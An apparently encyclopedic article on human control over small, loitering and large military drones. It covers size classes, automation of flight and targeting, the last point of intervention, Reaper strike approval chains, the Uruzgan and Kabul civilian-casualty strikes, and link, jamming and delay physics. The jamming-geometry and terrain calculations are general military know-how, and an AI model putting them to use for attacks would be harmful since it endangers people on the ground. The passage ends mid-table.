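# Human control and autonomy in small tactical and loitering unmanned aircraft

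## Sizes of unmanned aircraft and what it means to control one

An unmanned aircraft flies without a pilot on board. Armed forces use these aircraft to watch the ground, relay radio signals, correct artillery fire and attack. They vary widely in size. A soldier can throw some of the smallest into the air, while the American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a reconnaissance jet, regularly weighs about 32,000 pounds (14.5 tonnes) in flight, according to *Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots.

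An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of the aircraft, its control station, its radio links and the people who run it. One person can operate a small drone, while a large aircraft needs several crews in shifts and a staff of analysts, according to *A Comprehensive Approach to Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military research centre in Germany that works on NATO air power. In some systems the crew can call off an attack until a moment before impact, while in others they lose that ability at launch.

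### Size classes

The US Department of Defense sorts military unmanned aircraft into five Groups by maximum take-off weight, normal operating altitude and speed. NATO sorts them into three Classes, mainly by weight. The US figures below come from the US Army field manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023). The NATO figures come from the alliance's September 2009 classification guide, as printed in the JAPCC's *Strategic Concept of Employment for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in NATO* (2010).

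| Class | Take-off weight | Normal operating altitude | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Group 1 | up to 20 lb (9 kg) | below 1,200 ft (370 m) | below 100 knots (185 km/h) | RQ-11 Raven |
| US Group 2 | 21–55 lb (10–25 kg) | below 3,500 ft (1,070 m) | 101–250 knots (187–463 km/h) | ScanEagle |
| US Group 3 | 56–1,320 lb (25–600 kg) | below 18,000 ft (5,500 m) | 101–250 knots (187–463 km/h) | RQ-7B Shadow |
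| US Group 4 | over 1,320 lb (600 kg) | below 18,000 ft (5,500 m) | any | MQ-1C Gray Eagle |
| US Group 5 | over 1,320 lb (600 kg) | above 18,000 ft (5,500 m) | any | MQ-9 Reaper |
| NATO Class I, micro | under 2 kg | up to 200 ft (60 m) | no criterion | Black Widow |
| NATO Class I, mini | 2–20 kg | up to 3,000 ft (900 m) | no criterion | Raven |
| NATO Class I, small | 20–150 kg | up to 5,000 ft (1,500 m) | no criterion | Luna |
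| NATO Class II | 150–600 kg | up to 10,000 ft (3,000 m) | no criterion | Hermes 450 |
| NATO Class III, medium-altitude | over 600 kg | up to 45,000 ft (13,700 m) | no criterion | Predator B (the MQ-9) |
| NATO Class III, high-altitude | over 600 kg | up to 65,000 ft (19,800 m) | no criterion | Global Hawk |

Both schemes are still in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the same five Groups and three Classes. The Army published a new edition of its manual in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). The US Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy*, a response to Pentagon guidance of July 2025, still sets its rules by Group. The finer divisions vary more. One article in the JAPCC's *Countering Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* puts the line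 between mini and small at 15 kg instead of 20 kg, and defines micro aircraft by an energy limit of 66 joules.

Agencies can disagree even about which group an aircraft belongs to. The Army puts the MQ-9 Reaper in Group 5 and the FAA puts it in Group 4, probably because the two groups share a minimum weight and differ only in altitude.

Most of the boundaries are based on air safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon capped Group 2 at 55 pounds because US civil rules use that figure for a small unmanned aircraft. NATO's 150 kg boundary is the weight at which its certification standards begin to apply, and 600 kg is the civil limit for a light sport aircraft. UK military doctrine, since withdrawn, also classified aircraft mainly by the risk they pose to other people's lives, measured chiefly by weight. None of these boundaries depends on who chooses a target. Some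 analysts have complained that the US Groups indicate little about an aircraft's level of automation, and that Group 3 is too broad to be useful.

### What size limits

Designers must divide a fixed take-off weight among the structure, the engine, the fuel or batteries, and the payload (cameras, radios, weapons). On a small aircraft, very little is left for the payload. Class I aircraft generally carry a fixed daylight or infrared camera, according to the JAPCC. Class II aircraft may have a ball-shaped sensor mount with a laser that measures distance and marks targets for guided weapons. Class III aircraft can add radar, equipment for intercepting signals, and weapons. Even on a Class III aircraft, weapons under the wings add drag and reduce the amount of fuel it can carry, so it stays up for less time.

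Small aircraft also have less electrical power to spare. On a battery-powered quadcopter, the motors, camera, radio and computer share one battery. As an illustration, suppose the motors need 200 watts and the battery lasts 30 minutes. A computer that draws another 20 watts for image recognition would cut the flight to about 27 minutes, and its weight would shorten the flight further. A large aircraft with an engine-driven generator can run the same computer with almost no loss of endurance.

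An aircraft's altitude affects the range of its radio link as well as its view. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 40 kilometres away at an altitude of 120 metres and about 310 kilometres away at 7,500 metres. Hills and buildings shorten both distances. Small aircraft also have little room for a large antenna, or for a dish that must stay pointed at a satellite while the aircraft turns. In the NATO guide, Class I and II aircraft stay within radio line of sight of their operators, and their normal mission radius ranges from 5 km for micro aircraft to 200 km for Class II. Only Class III aircraft have an unlimited radius, because they can use satellite links.

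Small and large drones differ most in endurance. A kilogram of fuel holds dozens of times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, although engines waste much of it, and a multirotor has to use power just to stay in the air. According to a handbook by the US military's counter-drone task force, cited in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), small drones can fly for 15 to 40 minutes and have a range of one to 10 miles (1.6 to 16 km), while large ones such as the MQ-9 can fly for 24 to 30 hours and have a range of more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km).

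Size affects human control indirectly. It helps determine how sharp a picture the operator gets, how long the aircraft can watch a place, and how far from the operator it can fly before the link breaks.

### Types of aircraft, and why size does not settle autonomy

The types of armed aircraft that matter most for human control cut across the weight classes. A large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the MQ-9, is reusable, and a crew flies it from a ground station, often over a satellite link. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and usually expendable, and its pilot steers by live video from a camera in the nose. A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and can wait over an area before it attacks. A one-way attack drone is also expendable, flies a long distance and, in its basic form, heads for coordinates that its users set before launch.

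Official terms don't clearly separate these types. The Pentagon has no public definition of a one-way attack drone, and the Congressional Research Service treats the term as another name for a loitering munition. The distinction matters because a person or a machine must still choose a target for an aircraft that waits, while one sent to fixed coordinates already has a target. The withdrawn British doctrine excluded from "unmanned aircraft" any system whose main purpose is to deliver a warhead and that is not meant to return. That definition leaves out most FPV attack drones, loitering munitions and one-way attack drones, so a government's assurance about how it operates its "unmanned aircraft" may not cover them.

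Autonomy does not rise or fall steadily with weight across these types. An FPV drone of a few kilograms, in its basic form, needs a pilot to fly it throughout the attack. A one-way attack drone on a pre-set route needs no operator after launch, and the US Army lists the best-known family of this type, the Iranian Shahed, in Group 3. The MQ-9 is heavier still and has a crew throughout its flight. Control can also vary within a type. The Congressional Research Service notes that some one-way attack drones may let an operator compare several possible targets before the attack, while users may program others in advance to hit a specific target. The Army wrote in 2023 that new technology allowed the use of small drones with "little to no operator interaction".

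The counter-drone handbook's medium size class includes both the Turkish TB2, an armed aircraft that lands and flies again, and the Shahed-136, which destroys itself in its attack. A reader can't tell from the size class what a crew can do once either aircraft is in the air.

### Flying the aircraft and choosing the target

"Control" covers both flight and targeting. Flight control means keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, and avoiding obstacles. Targeting means identifying, selecting, and engaging a target.

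Almost every drone automates some of its flight. A quadcopter would tip over within moments without a small computer that reads its motion sensors and adjusts each motor's speed many times a second. Even an FPV pilot only tells the aircraft how to tilt and climb, while software controls the individual motors. The next layer is navigation, which includes holding a height, following a course and flying from one point to another. The Army explains that an aircraft without a command signal needs satellite positioning to reach a specific point, although advanced models carry inertial sensors as a backup. Obstacle avoidance adds steering around trees, wires or other aircraft.

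This kind of automation can strengthen human control over an attack, because an operator who does not have to correct for wind can pay more attention to the picture. The UK government listed automatic take-off and landing, and holding height and speed, among functions that had been common for years. It said one purpose was to let the operator concentrate on the most important parts of the mission.

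The targeting functions are identifying, selecting and engaging. Identifying means judging what an object is, for example whether a truck carries ammunition or patients. Selecting means deciding which object in view to attack, and engaging means carrying out the attack. On a large remotely piloted aircraft, engaging is separate from flying because the crew releases a missile and the aircraft flies on. An FPV drone or a loitering munition is itself the weapon, so steering it in the final approach is also engaging the target. Software that helps with the flying in those last seconds therefore carries out part of the attack.

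The usual terms for automation do not follow this division. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reported in *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) that autonomy has no agreed definition and that states write their own legal definitions of an autonomous weapon. The withdrawn British doctrine called a system automated if it responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action. This was a very demanding standard, and the government concluded at the time that no fully autonomous weapon existed. Under these definitions, a munition that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored image of a tank could be called merely automated because it follows predefined rules, even though no human picked out the particular vehicle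 it hits.

Manufacturers can choose their own terms and, by contrast, often overstate autonomy. The same doctrine warned staff officers that companies call systems autonomous when the British military would call them automated, and told them to check how each company uses the word. It is safer to ask which function the software performs.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's role in the system's actions. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve an action before carrying it out. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts without waiting, while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can step in.

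The labels are clear enough for a single action but not for a whole weapon, because the human's role can differ between functions and change during an attack. In a loitering munition with a camera and a radio link, for example, software keeps the aircraft stable without the operator, so the human is out of the loop for stabilisation. The aircraft follows a planned route that the operator can change at any time, which puts the human on the loop for navigation. The operator studies the video, recognises a military vehicle and marks it on the screen, so the human is in the loop for identification and selection. Software then follows the marked vehicle in the video (target lock) and steers the aircraft into it (terminal guidance). The operator can break off the attack during this dive and is therefore on the loop. If the aircraft then drops behind a row of buildings and the radio link fails,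 the human is out of the loop for the rest of the engagement.

All three labels are true of this weapon on the same flight. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop to reassure a parliament, or autonomous flight and attack to impress a buyer. A claim about human control can be tested only if it specifies the function and the stage of the flight.

### Three conditions for intervention

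A person who is supposed to be able to prevent a wrong attack needs:

- the information to judge whether the attack should go ahead;
- the time to make that judgement;
- a working means to stop or redirect the attack.

All of these conditions must hold at once, and each can fail while the others hold. An operator may have a perfect link and twenty minutes to decide, but a picture too coarse to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a shovel. Another may see the target sharply and have a working abort command, but get only a second or two between recognising a civilian car and the impact.

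The US Army distinguishes up to four links on a drone in use: a satellite-positioning signal, a downlink for video, a downlink for flight data such as height and speed, and an uplink for commands. Video and commands travel in opposite directions and can fail separately, so an operator who has lost only the uplink can still watch the attack and understand that it is a mistake, but cannot intervene.

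Designers can trade these conditions against one another. The Army describes loitering as a way to give the controller time to decide when and what to strike. Loitering often gives the controller a better look as well, but the link has to hold for longer.

### The last point of intervention

The last point of intervention is the last moment when a human command can stop or redirect the attack. It always comes before impact, because the command needs time to reach the aircraft and the aircraft needs time and space to turn away. The interval between this point and impact depends on the system.

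In a hypothetical ten-minute flight, the aircraft takes off at 0:00 and reaches the target area at 6:00. At 9:40 its camera is close enough to show what the target is, and at 10:00 the aircraft hits it. Each row of the table has a different aircraft and link.

| Aircraft and link | Last point of intervention | Time left until impact | What the operator can know by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone, fixed coordinates, no link after launch | 0:00 | 10 minutes | Only what people learned about the place before launch |
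| Loitering munition that selects its own target; link reaches only to the edge of the area | 6:00 | 4 minutes | Which area it will search, but not what it will hit |
| FPV drone with target lock and terminal guidance; link fails near the ground | 9:50 | 10 seconds | What ten seconds of clear video show |
| FPV drone under manual control; link holds to the end | about 9:59 | about 1 second | Nearly everything the camera shows |

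An early last chance to intervene does not always mean weak control. If the target of the one-way attack drone is a fuel depot that analysts have studied for weeks, the people who launch it may know a great deal about the target and have had plenty of time to decide. The remaining risk is that something changes during the ten minutes, such as a bus stopping beside the depot. The loitering munition in the second row is a harder case because its operator loses the ability to intervene before there is any particular target to judge, and skill or care afterwards cannot make up for that.

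Even when the last point of intervention comes late, the operator can have little time to decide. The important measure is the decision window, the time between when the operator can recognise the target and the last point of intervention. It is about 19 seconds in the bottom row and 10 seconds in the row above, although the two aircraft may look identical from the ground.

The last point at which the operator can intervene can also change during a flight without the operator's knowledge. A pilot who expects to keep control until 9:59 may lose the link at 9:50, and what the aircraft does next depends on how its designers programmed it. Under the withdrawn British doctrine, every armed remotely piloted aircraft had an assured procedure for a lost link, which might be to circle, climb to regain the signal or return to base. An FPV drone with terminal guidance may instead continue its attack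 on the target its pilot marked, even though the pilot can no longer intervene.

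## How crews control large remotely piloted aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper can weigh 10,500 pounds (4,760 kg) at take-off and stay in the air for 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. It carries Hellfire missiles and guided bombs. A pilot flies it and a sensor operator works its cameras and laser, both from a ground control station that may be on another continent. Analysts, lawyers and commanders are also involved. Few armed drones give people as much time to watch or as many chances to object, so the Reaper is a good test of whether more people and more time lead to better control.

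### Launch, handover and automatic flight

Two crews usually share a flight, which the US Air Force calls remote split operations. According to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a launch-and-recovery crew at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the continental United States commands the rest of the mission over a long-distance link. The Air Force says it splits the work so that fewer people have to deploy and it can run several flights from one place. The delay on a satellite link also makes it hard to land an aircraft by hand from thousands of kilometres away.

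A 27-hour flight lasts longer than anyone's shift, so crews make further handovers during the mission. The pilot who fires may not have been on duty when surveillance began, and would then know about the earlier hours only from colleagues' notes and briefings.

Much of the flying on large aircraft can be automatic, including take-off, landing, and holding height and speed. If an MQ-9 loses communications, it can fly by itself to a preprogrammed area until its crew regains control (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). In the Air Force's published account of a strike, however, people identify and select the target, and the pilot pulls the trigger.

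### From target to clearance

That account comes from Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an undated article by an Air Force public affairs airman. It still mentions the MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, which the Air Force retired in 2018, so the details may have changed since.

Thompson describes two kinds of strike. In a deliberate strike, staff nominate and vet the target in advance. An air operations centre then checks it against the rules of engagement, matches a weapon to it and estimates the harm to nearby civilians. In a dynamic strike, the target turns up during the mission. Most strikes by the Creech wing were dynamic, according to an officer there.

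In a dynamic strike, the aircrew reports a possible target to a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who directs air attacks for ground troops. The JTAC reports the target to the ground force commander. The commander works with a targeteer, who estimates the collateral damage, and a judge advocate, a military lawyer who checks that the strike complies with the law of armed conflict. If the commander is satisfied, he asks the first one-star general in his chain of command for approval. The JTAC then gives the pilot a standard attack briefing, the pilot briefs the sensor operator, and the crew waits for final clearance. The process can take a few minutes or several hours. Fighter and bomber crews follow the same procedure.

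Each person in the chain has a different way of stopping the attack:

| Person | How they can stop the strike | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Approving general | Refuse approval | Before clearance |
| Ground force commander | Decline to ask for approval, or call the strike off | Before release; afterwards only through the JTAC and crew |
| Targeteer and judge advocate | Advise against it; the commander decides | Before approval |
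| JTAC | Withhold clearance or order an abort | Before release, and for some weapons after it |
| Pilot | Not fire | Release |
| Sensor operator | Speak up before release; move the laser afterwards | Shortly before impact |
| Video analysts | Report what they see | As long as someone reads the report in time |

The crew's power to refuse has limits. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, subordinates can generally cancel or suspend an attack when new information emerges, such as civilians walking into view, but generally not because they disagree with the commander's judgement of whether the expected harm is proportionate. A sensor operator who spots a child therefore has a stronger basis for stopping than one who thinks the case against the target is weak.

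People outside the crew also watch the aircraft's video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* traces the video's route in a 2010 operation. Analysts worked in pairs, one watching the screen and the other typing conclusions. Screeners sent these conclusions by text chat to a mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada, who worked with the aircrew. A special operations headquarters in Kandahar received the same video and the written commentary. Most of the people watching could affect the attack only by typing a message to someone else.

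### Steering a missile after release

The crew can still intervene after launching a laser-guided Hellfire. The sensor operator keeps a laser on the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light detected by a seeker in its nose. Because the missile follows the laser spot rather than an image of the target, the operator can redirect it by moving the spot. The crew can hit a moving target in the same way. A researcher described in FlaglerLive watching a three-person Royal Air Force crew kill a man on a moving motorcycle from a Reaper 20,000 feet (6,100 metres) above him.

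Deliberately making a guided weapon miss is officially called a post-launch abort, and crews call the redirection "shift cold". For example, if civilians walk towards the target while the missile is in the air, the JTAC can order the abort, and the sensor operator then moves the laser to a place where the explosion should harm nobody.

According to Just Security, the manoeuvre requires sharp live video, free of cloud. Someone must notice the civilians, weigh the value of the target against the danger at the new point of impact, and give the order early enough for the missile to change course, all within a flight that can last less than 30 seconds. A longer flight gives the crew more time to react but also leaves more time for civilians to enter the area. A 2,000-pound bomb has to land much farther from bystanders than a Hellfire, whose warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kg).

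Before a deliberate strike, planners can choose safe places to divert the missile. Creech's crews mostly carried out dynamic strikes, in which planners often know too little about the surroundings to choose them. US doctrine on close air support calls the post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and tells planners not to present it to decision-makers as a way of reducing collateral damage. A commander who approved a doubtful strike because the crew could steer the missile away would be relying on an option that often isn't available.

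The MQ-9 Reaper carries the GBU-38, a satellite-guided bomb that heads for coordinates set before release. Crews typically cannot redirect such a weapon after release. A Reaper crew's last chance to intervene can therefore come either at release or shortly before impact, depending on the weapon.

### A medium aircraft: the Bayraktar TB2

The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 weighs about 700 kg at take-off, roughly a seventh as much as a Reaper. Its manufacturer, Baykar, describes a ground station for a pilot, a payload operator and a mission commander, so the crew is no smaller than the Reaper's, but it can need much less support. The basic TB2 has a line-of-sight radio link and no satellite link, although Baykar has also built a version with one. The basic version's ground station must be within a few hundred kilometres of the aircraft, and a single station can handle the whole flight without handing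 control to a crew on another continent.

The TB2 also drops small laser-guided bombs, so its crew can in principle move the laser spot after release. The main difference in control comes from the organisation that flies the aircraft, not from the weapon. Analysts, lawyers and a general's approval are part of that organisation, and a country can buy a TB2 without building any of it. The country could send the video to a headquarters over ordinary ground networks, or leave the decision to the mission commander. Leaving it to the mission commander removes several independent checks, but it puts the person who decides in front of the same screen as the crew, which was not the case in the first of the two strikes below.

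### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Two SUVs and a pickup truck were driving through the hills 3.5 miles (5.6 km) from about a dozen of the American soldiers, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians.

US forces watched the convoy for more than four hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) lists a Predator crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 aircraft, and the unit on the ground. The Predator crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports from the investigation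 file that the commander in Florida doubled the staff at every position. The extra staff watched the same video, and the camera's field of view remained narrow.

The ground unit could not see the convoy and depended on what others told it. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes a radio transcript in which the unit asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator replied that they were more like "adolescents or teens", and the pilot added "early teens". These answers made the warning about children, which might have stopped the attack, easier to reconcile with a group of fighters.

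Senior officers were also unclear about the analysts' role. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, was surprised to learn that a civilian contractor had overseen the other video analysts. An Army captain had ordered the strike based partly on the contractor's analysis.

Helicopters carried out the attack, and the U.S. Air Force (2010) stated that its remotely piloted aircraft had released no weapons. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, but the first missiles had already hit.

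The exact number of dead remains uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's official *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times later reported at least 15 dead. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* counts 23 compensation payments for the dead and 12 survivors.

McHale found that the ground commander had patiently let the situation develop for hours, but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. The drone crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or played down information that the convoy might not be an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan had failed to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces there, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

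### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The second strike took place during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. U.S. Central Command (2021), which ran the operation, said that in the 36 hours before the strike it had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. One recurring detail was a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that the command linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m.

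The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group. The strike cell followed his car for eight hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparation for an attack. Officials noticed a computer bag like the one used in the airport bombing, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). They mistook water containers for explosives. One official told investigators that the men had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", according to Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm. Common Dreams, citing documents obtained by the New York Times, reported that analysts saw the driver's "erratic route" as an attempt to evade surveillance.

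At 4:51 in the afternoon, the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53, killing three men and seven children.

The approval chain was shorter than the one Thompson describes, and no American was on the ground near the car. Published accounts differ on who made the final decision. General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that the strike cell commander held the authority to fire, and Gulf News' *Botched drone strike in Kabul started with wrong car* adds that McKenzie had delegated that authority several days earlier. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* says that General Chris Donahue approved the strike.

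The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) gives the conclusions of the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. He also found that one child was visible in the video two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. He added that the child was not fully obvious even to people who reviewed the footage later. According to an earlier military inquiry, trees and a courtyard overhang had blocked part of the view.

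Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three unnamed sources who said that the CIA warned that children might be present after the missile had been launched, seconds before impact. The New York Times later confirmed that a CIA drone had also been watching, according to Common Dreams. A Hellfire can change course in flight, but with a few seconds left, a warning from another agency has almost no chance of reaching the sensor operator in time for them to steer the missile far enough away.

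### Do more people and more time help?

In both strikes, people had working controls and hours in which to call off the attack, but they were wrong about the target and did not correct the mistake in that time. Neither set of published findings attributes the strike to a broken link or a faulty autopilot.

These two disasters show that having enough people and time does not guarantee good control. They don't show whether it usually helps, or how often long observation prevents a disaster, because investigators study strikes that go wrong, while a crew that watches a car for six hours and then leaves it alone is rarely reported.

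There is some evidence that people identify what is in drone footage more accurately when they have more time to study it. Said's investigators found the child because they could go through the footage slowly. Airwars describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in which the targeting team had taken a child for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers recognised a small person only when they replayed the video on a 62-inch television. However, Airwars also cites a 2016 strike in Raqqa, Syria, in which coalition forces watched a building for six hours, mistook people in it for armed men and killed at least seven civilians.

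How a crew uses its surveillance time matters. McKenzie told reporters that the Kabul attack "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had lacked the "luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, the record of a person's routine that analysts normally build over days. Both statements can be true. The strike cell spent eight hours on the car but, by Central Command's own timeline, only about two minutes on the courtyard where the children were, which was all the time it had to judge who would die.

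Watching for longer can even make a mistake worse if observers start from a wrong premise. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a car carries a bomb. They then see four ambiguous events, such as a stop or a loaded bag, and treat each as twice as likely for a bomber as for an ordinary driver. Their estimate rises to 64%. If an ordinary driver is in fact just as likely to do all four things, the chance is still 10%. A longer watch would supply more such events and raise the estimate further.

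Adding people creates a similar problem. Twenty-two people who share a briefing and a video feed provide far fewer than 22 independent checks. Each additional team also adds a message that someone can garble or send too late. In Uruzgan the screeners could see the video but had no authority over the strike, which belonged to a ground commander who couldn't see it. In Kabul, if the CIA account is right, an agency outside the strike cell had the decisive information but could not deliver it in time. The information, time and means to stop the attack were spread across the system, and no one person had all three at once.

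Said considered the Kabul strike a unique case because of the threat and the time pressure, and he repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions from it about the wider drone programme. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the strike raises doubts about the programme's basic methods. Although the circumstances were unusual, the Uruzgan investigators had described much the same failure eleven years earlier, when observers settled on a threat and explained away the signs of civilians. Said's recommendations suggest that he saw better procedures as a remedy. He called for measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians before they fire.

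## Radio, satellite and fibre links, and what happens when they fail

Pilots of small drones routinely lose the link, often in the last seconds before impact, when the camera is closest to the target and the pilot could best judge it. By contrast, the published findings on Uruzgan and Kabul did not identify a broken link as a factor.

### What the link carries

The commands sent to an aircraft and the status data it sends back need very little link capacity, but its video needs far more. If a control station sends 50 command messages a second, each 100 bits long, the commands take up 5,000 bits per second. Colour video at a modest 1,280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 660 million bits per second before compression. Even when compressed to a hundredth of that, the video needs about 1,300 times as much capacity as the commands.

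The signal power that a receiver needs rises roughly in proportion to the data rate. With equal transmitters and antennas in open air, the video in this example would therefore reach only about a thirty-sixth as far as the commands. Designers can narrow the gap with a larger antenna on the ground, but limited weight and electrical power on the aircraft restrict the video transmitter. When capacity runs short, software may shrink the picture, send fewer frames or freeze on the last good one. The pilot may then still be able to send an abort command but be unable to see when one is needed.

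Large aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016) cites a 2010 US Air Force estimate that increasing daily patrols from 45 to 65 would raise the required data rate by 600%, mostly because of better sensors. Military satellites had too little capacity, so Predator and Reaper crews sent their video over commercial ones, which the Pentagon did not own and could not count on. A shortage of satellite capacity could leave a crew with less of the aircraft's footage. The military left some Predator video unencrypted because encryption slowed the live link, and hackers in Iraq and Afghanistan intercepted it with a $26 program.

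### The radio horizon

Most radio links on small drones need a fairly clear line between the two antennas, and the curve of the Earth limits how long that line can be. The maximum distance is

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometres and h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An antenna at height h has its horizon at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The lower atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. That gives the factor 4.12. The radio horizon is about 15% farther away than the horizon a camera sees.

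With a ground antenna 4 metres high, an aircraft at 100 metres has a radio horizon of about 49 km over smooth ground. At 4 metres the horizon is about 16 km, so a drone that descends this far to attack loses about two-thirds of its possible radio range.

Short-range FPV drones use radio links of roughly 15 km, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), so the Earth's curve alone would rarely cut them off. Trees, buildings and hills block the signal much sooner, and a weak transmitter has little signal to spare when they do. Suppose the target is 10 km from a pilot with a 4-metre antenna, and a row of 15-metre trees stands 500 metres in front of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the trees passes about 16 metres above the target, so a drone descending at 4 metres per second drops below the line four seconds before impact.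 If the trees stand 500 metres in front of the pilot instead, the line passes about 225 metres above the target, and the drone drops below it almost a minute before impact. Some of the signal bends around obstacles, especially at lower frequencies, so the picture may break up before it disappears.

The pilot therefore needs to know the terrain around both ends of the link to predict when control will end. A map and a tall mast may improve human control more than a better camera would.

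### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise or false signals on the frequency that a receiver uses. It succeeds if the unwanted signal is strong enough, compared with the wanted one, that the receiver can no longer pick out the message. In open air a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the jammer has power PJ at distance dJ from the aircraft, and the control station has power PC at distance dC, the ratio of the two signals at the aircraft is

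(PJ / PC) × (dC / dJ)²

If the pilot and the jammer transmit with the same power, and the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 1 km from the jammer, the jamming signal at the drone is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 500 metres from the jammer, it is 400 times as strong. Directional antennas and more noise-tolerant signal coding change the result, but the geometry always favours a jammer near the target.

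This calculation covers only the commands, which the aircraft receives. The video arrives at the pilot's antenna, which may be many kilometres away, so a jammer near the target can block the commands without interrupting the video.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, experts describe target lock, a response to jamming that lets software finish an attack after the link fails. A drone built without an antenna has no link to jam, but nobody can call it back. Other drones use cables, relays or satellites to keep the pilot connected.

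### Delay

Even when the link works, the operator sees events after a delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 36,000 km, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up to it and back down. Encoding the video, encrypting it and passing it through ground networks add more delay. According to Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, the total one-way delay for a large aircraft beyond line of sight is typically between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds. These figures come from a 2005 Dutch report, so newer equipment may have shorter delays.

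The delay affects both the picture sent to the operator and the command sent back. If each takes one second, a car at 50 km/h moves 28 metres between the moment the camera records it and the moment the aircraft responds. It moves further while the operator decides what to do.

Thirtyacre tested the effect of delay on 29 fighter pilots, who each flew 12 simulated dogfights without knowing the round-trip delay in advance. He scored their final positions from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to +1 (directly behind it). A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score in high-speed fights by about 0.4. With short delays, the pilots rolled past the angle they wanted. From about 0.75 seconds, they also struggled to control their speed. A dogfight is much harder than following a car from high above, so the size of the effect does not carry over to an ordinary Reaper strike. However, steering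 a small drone into a moving vehicle demands similarly quick corrections.

Satellites in low orbit, 500 to 2,000 km up, cut the signal's travel time to a few thousandths of a second when they pass overhead. General Atomics first flew its MQ-9A Reaper with such a link in December 2022, according to Overt Defense's *MQ-9A Performs Ground Breaking Flight Using LEO SATCOM* (2023). The company claims in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests showed much less delay and that crews can use the link in all phases of flight. If so, a distant crew could also land the aircraft. SOFREP's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Gets New Upgrade Improving Its Intel Gathering Capabilities* reports that an upgrade to the Reaper cut the delay to a tenth of what it had been.

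| Link | Minimum travel time, one way | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, 10 km | 0.00003 s | Usually under 0.1 s for FPV video, nearly all of it from the camera, encoding and screen |
| Fibre-optic cable, 20 km | 0.0001 s | About the same as direct radio |
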